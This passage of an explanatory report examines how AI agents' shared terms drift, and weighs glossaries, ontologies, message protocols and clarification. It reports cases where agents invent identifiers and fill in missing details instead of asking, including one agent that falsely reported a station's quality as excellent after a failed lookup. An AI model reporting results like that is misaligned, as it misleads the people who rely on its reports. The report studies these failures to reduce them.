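| June's model | 12% urgent | 25% urgent |

The new instructions account for most of the rise. They add 12 percentage points with the old model and 13 with the new one, while the new model adds 2 or 3 points. The firm could not make this comparison if the model's supplier had withdrawn January's version.

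The table still would not show whether the rule had changed. New instructions might describe a new situation, such as a longer queue, or redefine "urgent". A model receives both as text, so the firm has to read the instructions to tell a change of context from a change of rule.

### The price of removing context

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that language would be less efficient if words meant the same thing everywhere. When a listener can already infer part of what a speaker means from context, a fully explicit message repeats that part. An efficient language leaves it out, so its words look ambiguous to anyone who reads them without the context.

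Their argument uses entropy, which here measures how uncertain a listener is about the intended meaning. If meaning m has probability P(m), the entropy in bits is

H = −sum of P(m) × log₂ P(m).

Suppose "urgent" has two meanings. At the fraud desk, 90% of uses mean "money is at risk", and at the help desk, 90% mean "a customer is waiting". If the desks use the word equally often, a reader who doesn't know which desk wrote it will find the two meanings equally likely, and the entropy is 1 bit. For a reader who knows the desk, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. Knowing the desk therefore removes more than half the uncertainty without the writer adding anything.

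Piantadosi and colleagues describe a trade-off between clarity and ease. Pilots say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B" because the longer names are harder to confuse over a noisy radio, though they take more time and effort to say. Pronouns are short but ambiguous on their own. "She" could refer to almost any woman, but context usually makes the reference clear. A firm that replaced "urgent" with a full description of each case would gain clarity but lose the speed that makes a label useful.

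The experiment on language models by Regneri and colleagues offers some support. Replacing every use of 20 or more pairs of words with merged words made the models better at predicting text overall. This may be partly because the task became easier, since a model no longer had to choose between "mango" and "papaya". The models did worse on passages that contained merged words with unrelated senses than on other passages. When the researchers replaced only half the uses, overall accuracy did not change significantly.

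Piantadosi and colleagues present their argument as an answer to Noam Chomsky, who cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. The linguist Peter Svenonius replies in *Language is only used for communication* that they misunderstood Chomsky, who is concerned with language as a biological capacity for structured computation. The entropy calculation holds regardless of who is right about what language is for.

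The calculation assumes, as Piantadosi and colleagues do, that speaker and listener have very similar expectations about words and are equally able to use the context. An agent that read the help desk's "urgent" with the fraud desk's expectations would misunderstand it 90% of the time. Anyone who reads January's labels in June runs the same risk. If the firm stored the word without the desk, the queue or the instructions, it discarded the information that made a short label sufficient.

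## What glossaries, formal languages and clarification can fix

A firm can keep some of that information by recording each label's meaning along with the label. The simplest record is a glossary that all agents and staff consult.

### Glossaries and pinned definitions

At the invented payments firm, a useful entry for "verified" might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Test | A member of staff has phoned the supplier on a number the firm had before the invoice arrived |
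| Counts | Harlow Ltd, phoned on the number in its 2023 contract |
| Does not count | Brell & Co, whose details match the public register but whom nobody has phoned |
| Version | 3, in force from 1 May (version 2 also accepted a reply by email) |
| Who can change it | The compliance officer |

An agent that read this entry would be unlikely to do what Agent E did at the end of its chain of hand-offs, which was to treat a match in the register as verification. The examples matter as much as the test. "Phoned" might or might not include leaving a voicemail, and defining it would introduce more words to interpret. An example at least settles the cases that closely resemble it.

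*Semantic Drift Between Agents* recommends a single glossary for all agents because it gives a firm one place to make corrections. Any two agents that share a term can come to understand it differently, and 12 agents form 66 pairs. If all 12 work from one glossary entry, the firm can compare each agent with that entry, which takes 12 checks instead of 66. The post acknowledges that agents may still interpret the entry differently, and it reports no experiment.

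A glossary can restore a definition that somebody dropped, but it will probably do much less to stop a term's boundary from moving while people have the definition in front of them. Shared instructions helped the judges in He and colleagues' study agree about some rules more than others, and the students in Levari's study kept widening what they counted as "blue" despite instructions to be consistent.

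Glossaries also change, so a firm may pin its definitions, which means fixing the version an agent uses until somebody deliberately replaces it. Without pinning, an agent that had copied version 2 into its notes might go on accepting emails after 1 May without anyone knowing. Pinning shows which version each agent uses, but somebody still has to update each agent. Old records also remain unclear unless they show the version next to the label. Without it, a reader in June can't tell whether a supplier that staff marked "verified" in March had only answered an email.

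The main drawback of a glossary is upkeep. When the firm introduces instant transfers, somebody has to decide how its existing terms apply to them. If nobody does, each agent will apply the terms in its own way while citing the same entry.

### One meaning per team

A single glossary gives each term one meaning for everyone, but different parts of an organisation may need different meanings. Software designers often let a term's meaning differ between parts and translate it when information passes from one to another. Within each part, people, documents and programs all use the term in the same sense. Eric Evans called such a part a "bounded context" in his 2003 book *Domain-Driven Design*.

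The fraud desk and the help desk could each keep their own sense of "urgent" in this way. When the fraud desk passes on an urgent case, the firm's software can relabel it "money at risk". Translation in the other direction is harder. The help desk's label shows that a customer is waiting but not whether any money is at risk, and translation can't add that missing fact, so the software should mark the case "not yet assessed" instead of guessing.

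Translating between desks lets each one keep its short label, and a private agreement about what a label means does no harm as long as it stays within the desk. But drift can return if a desk changes how it uses a label and the translation rule stays the same. If the help desk starts calling tickets urgent because customers sound angry, the software will keep translating "urgent" by the old rule without producing an error.

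Adding teams also increases the number of translations needed. Six teams that all exchange cases directly need up to 30 one-way translations. With a common vocabulary, they need only 12, one into it and one out of it for each team, but all six must agree on that vocabulary.

### Typed fields and ontologies

A firm can restrict what agents can write instead of asking them to read a definition. A typed field accepts only certain kinds of value, such as a date or an item from a list. An ontology can supply the list, define each item and specify how the items relate to each other.

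*The Semantic Training Gap*, a 2026 paper from Siemens, shows why factories need an ontology. The same temperature sensor may be TT-4201 to process engineers, %IW64 in the machine's controller and ReflowZone4 in the production software. An agent that sees all three names may treat them as three sensors, but an ontology can record that they refer to the same one.

While testing a platform with several agents, the paper's author found three ways in which the agents' understanding could diverge:

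- **Separate tools.** One access point offered four tools and another offered none, so two agents could receive the same question and give structurally different answers.
- **Separate versions.** Nothing ensured that two agents used the same version of the factory's definitions.
- **Free-text identifiers.** Agents could write any plausible name for a machine, and only one of those names would match the factory's records.

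The paper calls all of this semantic drift, but the first is a difference in what agents can do, and the third is usually a constant mismatch. The second can produce drift, because when an update reaches one agent but not another, only the updated agent changes how it uses a term.

The author then ran a controlled experiment on a different, simulated platform. The model Qwen3-32B received 72 ordinary questions about six industries, such as one about failures at "the bonding station". To look up the answer, it had to give the station's identifier. In one condition it could write anything, and in the other it had to choose from identifiers that the ontology supplied.

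With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), and only 14 queries returned correct results. With the ontology, it invented none and all 72 results were correct. The paper is inconsistent about the other 27 free-text queries. Its table lists them as valid queries that returned nothing, but its text attributes 27 empty results to the invented identifiers.

In an earlier case from the same project, an agent asked about the bonding station searched for "BOND-1", an identifier it had invented. The station's identifier was S4, so the search found no records, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of defect reports on its line that week.

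The result is good evidence for restricting identifiers but much weaker evidence for ontologies. The software rejects anything not on the list, so the 0% was guaranteed. The author acknowledges that a plain list without definitions or relations would probably have removed most of the errors. The experiment also used only one model in a simulated factory, and it did not measure drift because it did not follow any term over time.

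A check on identifiers cannot detect a valid identifier used with the wrong meaning. S4 is the bonding station in the aerospace ontology and the tablet press in the pharmaceutical one. An agent with the wrong ontology could send "S4", pass the check and retrieve data about the wrong machine. "Verified" has the same problem. If the field accepts "yes" or "no", Agent E can still enter "yes" after looking at the public register. The firm would do better to require facts instead of a judgement, namely the date of the call, the number called and where the firm got the number.

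*G2CP* (2026) proposes that agents refer to items in a shared graph by the same identifiers, so that they need not match names as they work. This works well for a particular machine or supplier. For a category such as "high-risk", it ensures only that two agents cite the same definition, and they may still disagree about which payments meet it.

### When the ontology itself changes

People revise ontologies, and agents may keep using a concept's name after its meaning has changed. The payments firm could run into any of these changes:

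| Change between versions | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New name | "Verified" becomes "phone-verified" | A search for the old name misses new records |
| New definition | A reply by email no longer counts | Old and new records look the same but meet different tests |
| Split | "Verified" becomes "phoned" and "visited" | Nobody can sort the old records without checking them |
| Change to a related concept | "Sanctioned party" now includes companies that such a party owns | "High-risk" covers more payments, although nobody has edited its entry |

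The last kind is the easiest to miss because an ontology defines its concepts partly by their relations, so an editor who changes one entry can also change what many others cover. If "high-risk" changed in this way, comparing the two versions of its entry would not show the change.

Professional classifications change in similar ways. In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual merged Asperger's disorder into autism spectrum disorder. Anyone who compares diagnoses from before and after the merger has to allow for it.

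*The Semantic Training Gap* proposes keeping a dated, unalterable copy of each version of the vocabulary, making all agents in a session use the same version, and attaching its number to every result. A reader can then find out which definition applied. An old result may still be impossible to convert to the new definition, because its record may lack the necessary facts.

According to the paper, writing an ontology takes four to eight hours per industry, plus one to three days of research. The paper's examples had only 6 to 14 stations each, while a real factory can have hundreds or thousands of pieces of equipment. Two business units may also define "cycle time" differently, and people have to settle that before anyone can write the entry.

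### Languages that define messages by beliefs

In the 1990s, researchers tried to help agents understand one another by standardising their messages. The first widely used language for this was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), a KQML message named an action, such as "tell" or "ask-if", and had separate fields for its content, the content's language and the ontology that defined its terms. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later produced a stricter standard that defined each action by the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions.

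In FIPA's approach, an agent may "inform" another agent of a claim only if it believes the claim, does not think the other agent already knows it, and intends to make the other agent believe it. These conditions define informing exactly, and so distinguish it from requesting or promising.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside an agent can check conditions on what it believes. If an agent announces that it is raining, an observer can check the weather but not whether the agent believes the announcement. Even finding a list called "beliefs" in the agent's program would not show what it believes, since two programs can have identical lists and behave differently. A standard needs a test that shows which agent broke it, and a rule about private beliefs doesn't provide one.

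The conditions also ruled out useful messages. At the end of a negotiation, a buyer may repeat the agreed price to make the deal official. Under a strict reading of the conditions, the buyer could not "inform" the seller of the price, because both sides already know it.

According to *G2CP*, Singh proposed defining messages by social commitments, which others can observe. For example, a bidder at an auction owes the money whether or not they intended to pay. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), which continues this line of work, gives the example of a football game, whose state changes when the referee calls a foul but not when a player shouts "foul".

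Singh's approach makes it possible to check who promised what, but it does not define the words in the promise. If Agent C commits to the statement that Harlow Ltd is "verified", the others can hold it responsible for a false statement only if they agree on what would make it false. FIPA's message format had a field for naming an ontology, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that this "named the problem without solving it". An agent can name an ontology in that field and still apply it incorrectly.

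Neither language became a general standard for agents on the web. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, say this was mainly because both languages depended on hand-built ontologies, which made them rigid, expensive to maintain and hard to connect to ordinary web services. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) adds that FIPA's system relied on a central directory, which was poorly suited to the open web.

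### What current protocols specify

Today's protocols specify much less about meaning. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give work to another. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols and judged that 13 explicitly specify how messages travel. They named only A2A, Agora and PXP as having relatively explicit support for clarifying messages, aligning context or verifying interpretations. A protocol can correctly deliver the message "Book a flight to Springfield" without showing whether the sender meant the city in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts.

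The A2A protocol defines when a task is "completed" or "rejected", but not what would make a supplier "verified". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", and agents describe themselves and their skills in ordinary text. Their messages can contain text, files or any structured data.

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the sending agent cannot see the receiving agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The sender can therefore judge how the receiver interprets a word only from the receiver's answers, which is the situation Singh described in 1998.

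An A2A client must state which version of the protocol it is using, and an agent that does not support that version returns an error. A2A has no standard field for stating the version of a firm's vocabulary, so an agent using version 2 of the definition of "verified" can send the word to one using version 3 without any warning. A firm could add this check as an extension, because A2A lets an agent require its clients to comply with extensions.

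### Whether agents should use human language

*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that better protocols will not be enough, because human language is the wrong medium for agents. A language model loses detail when it turns its internal lists of numbers into words. Many different internal states can lead to the same sentence, so the receiver cannot recover the sender's state. Zhou and colleagues argue that the resulting errors build up from message to message until the agents' behaviour diverges, and they call for models trained from the start to exchange structured messages.

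The receiver of a message needs only the distinctions in the sender's state that affect the task. Two states that both lead to "Pay Harlow Ltd $400 today" may differ in thousands of details that have no bearing on the payment. A sentence does lose detail, but a typed field with six possible values loses far more, so this loss is not in itself a reason to prefer structured messages.

Zhou and colleagues measure the total loss by adding up the squared difference between the sender's state and the receiver's reconstruction at every step. This sum cannot fall as messages accumulate, even if every receiver is as well informed as the last, so the mathematics doesn't show that understanding gets worse either. Zeng's DeepSeek agents, for example, lost almost nothing after the first hand-off.

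Two copies of one model might preserve more detail by exchanging their internal numbers instead of words. But different models represent things differently, and people could not read the messages. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human language makes agents easier to interpret and oversee. A compromise is to put the facts that must be preserved into typed fields and leave the rest in ordinary language. If the meaning of "verified" then starts to drift, a person can at least compare the word with the recorded phone call.

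### Whether agents can ask

People rely less on definitions than on asking. Linguists call the moves by which speakers notice and correct a misunderstanding repair. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The same three kinds of signal appeared in every language:

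- an open request, such as "Huh?"
- a request about one part of the message, such as "Who?"
- a proposed interpretation for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?"

People tended to signal a problem as specifically as they could, which left the speaker less to do. The whole exchange was on average no longer than the remark it repaired, so repair is quick as well as common. However, many of the problems involved hearing rather than meaning, and the speakers were friends and relatives talking face to face or in sign language. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that in writing, people often start a repair that nobody completes.

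Some AI agents can ask for clarification, so the common claim that they cannot is false in general. *Semantic Drift Between Agents* makes this claim, arguing that agents have no channel for discussing what a message means and have to act on the text they receive. But an A2A agent can pause a task and report that it needs more input. Under the July 2026 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool can reply "input_required" and list its questions, and the client then repeats the request with the answers attached. Yuan and colleagues gave MCP no credit for clarification in April, which looks too harsh because MCP already had a way of asking, which the July version replaced.

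Being able to ask a question does not guarantee a useful answer. In the firm's chain of hand-offs, Agent E could have asked Agent D what "verified" meant. Agent D had dropped the definition but could still have replied, "Staff have phoned them." It could not have added that the number had to be one the firm already had, because Agent C had left that out. For Agent E to learn this, its question would have had to reach Agent C or the officer.

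### When models ask

Models often fail to ask for clarification when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several tests of this. In one, all ten models asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to make up missing details rather than ask for them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Meiklejohn (2026) breaks down their results in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, where failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8% of failures. That share probably understates the problem, since annotators have little reason to think an agent should have asked when the record shows no sign of confusion.

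Some models ask for too much clarification and others for too little. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents long tasks with information missing, and a simulated user who could supply it. Agents that asked questions still performed worse than they did with full instructions. Another model judged the questions. Among trials in which the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38%, and Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked for too little clarification in 26% of trials overall and in 48% of trials where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but difficult tasks could also make both poor questions and failure more likely.

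Telling a model to ask for clarification does not solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also describes models falling back on safe, generic questions.

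Li and colleagues therefore train models with a reward for useful questions. They measure how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model predict the correct answer:

gain = ln(probability with the reply) − ln(probability without it).

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the question is vague and the reply raises the probability only from 20% to 25%, the gain is about 0.22. A second reward, which depends on whether the request was ambiguous, is meant to teach the model when to ask.

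The person also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, treats this as a separate requirement from whether the information would help. The compliance officer can say whether a reply by email counts as verification, but may not know which database field the agent should update.

### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Repair begins when somebody notices a problem. *Silent Semantic Drift*, a blog post by normalphd, gives an invented example in which nobody does. A buyer's agent asks a seller's agent to "send the standard concentration", and each agent looks up "standard" in its own company's catalogue. The catalogues differ, but each gives a clear answer, so neither agent has any reason to ask, and both record a successful order. This is a standing mismatch rather than drift unless one catalogue has changed, but drift can stay hidden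 in the same way.

Asking only when in doubt does not help here, because the agent decides whether to ask based on its own uncertainty. Suppose a question takes 1 unit of the payments firm's staff time and a misread instruction wastes 10. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of misreading is above 10%. Agent E estimates a 5% chance that it has misread "verified", so it doesn't ask. If the real chance is 60%, the firm loses 6 units on average to save 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* builds on the same principle, since its agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. Li and colleagues' training can do somewhat better because it uses the correct answers, so it can train a model to avoid readings that have often proved wrong, but not to recognise a firm's private definition that never appeared in training.

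Adding more agents may not help either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates between agents on tasks such as medical questions and coding. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from an error or to act on a correction. In a comparison with 500 successful debates, a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Part of that gap follows almost by definition, since a group that keeps a wrong framing is unlikely to reach the right answer.

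Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents running on the same model may share blind spots and leave one another's assumptions unchallenged. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. The agents debated facts rather than the meaning of labels, but an agent that has misread "verified" is probably also more likely to discover its mistake from the record of a phone call than from another agent with the same default reading.

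A firm can also require confirmation when nobody is in doubt, especially before an action that is hard to reverse. One company quoted in the MCP announcement plans to have its tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. If Agent E writes, "I will pay all verified suppliers today," the officer will approve. If it writes, "I will pay Brell & Co, whose details match the public register," the officer can see the mistake. The second message is a proposed interpretation, the third kind of repair signal, and it works because it includes a case on which the two readings differ. Certifying a vocabulary applies the same idea to many cases in advance.

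The table lists the remedies alongside the causes of drift. It includes standing mismatches because they produce the same errors. It omits formal message types such as "inform" because they specify what kind of message an agent sends, not which cases the words in the message cover.

| Cause | Glossary | Translation between teams | Typed fields and ontologies | Questions and confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
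| Private pacts between partners | Gives outsiders a meaning to check against | Strong while the pact stays inside one team | Block new labels, but not new uses of old ones | Newcomers may ask, but the partners have no reason to |
| Training for reward | Weak, since training can change how a model reads the entry; countermeasures belong in the training | Weak, since the translation assumes the old meaning | Check the form of a message, not its meaning | Weak unless the agent has to give concrete cases |
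| Details lost in hand-offs | Strong if every agent consults it | Little effect | Strong for details that have a required field | Strong if the question reaches someone who has the original |
| Boundaries that move with recent cases | Weak, since the wording stays the same | Little effect | Help if they record facts instead of judgements | Weak unless the cases include old ones |
| Official changes of definition | Strong if entries have dates | Strong if someone updates the translation | Strong if records keep their version number | Useful for old records without a version |
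| Standing mismatch | Helps if the entry includes disputed cases | Strong once someone has found the mismatch | Strong for identifiers, weaker for categories | Strong if one side notices or the confirmation includes a disputed case |
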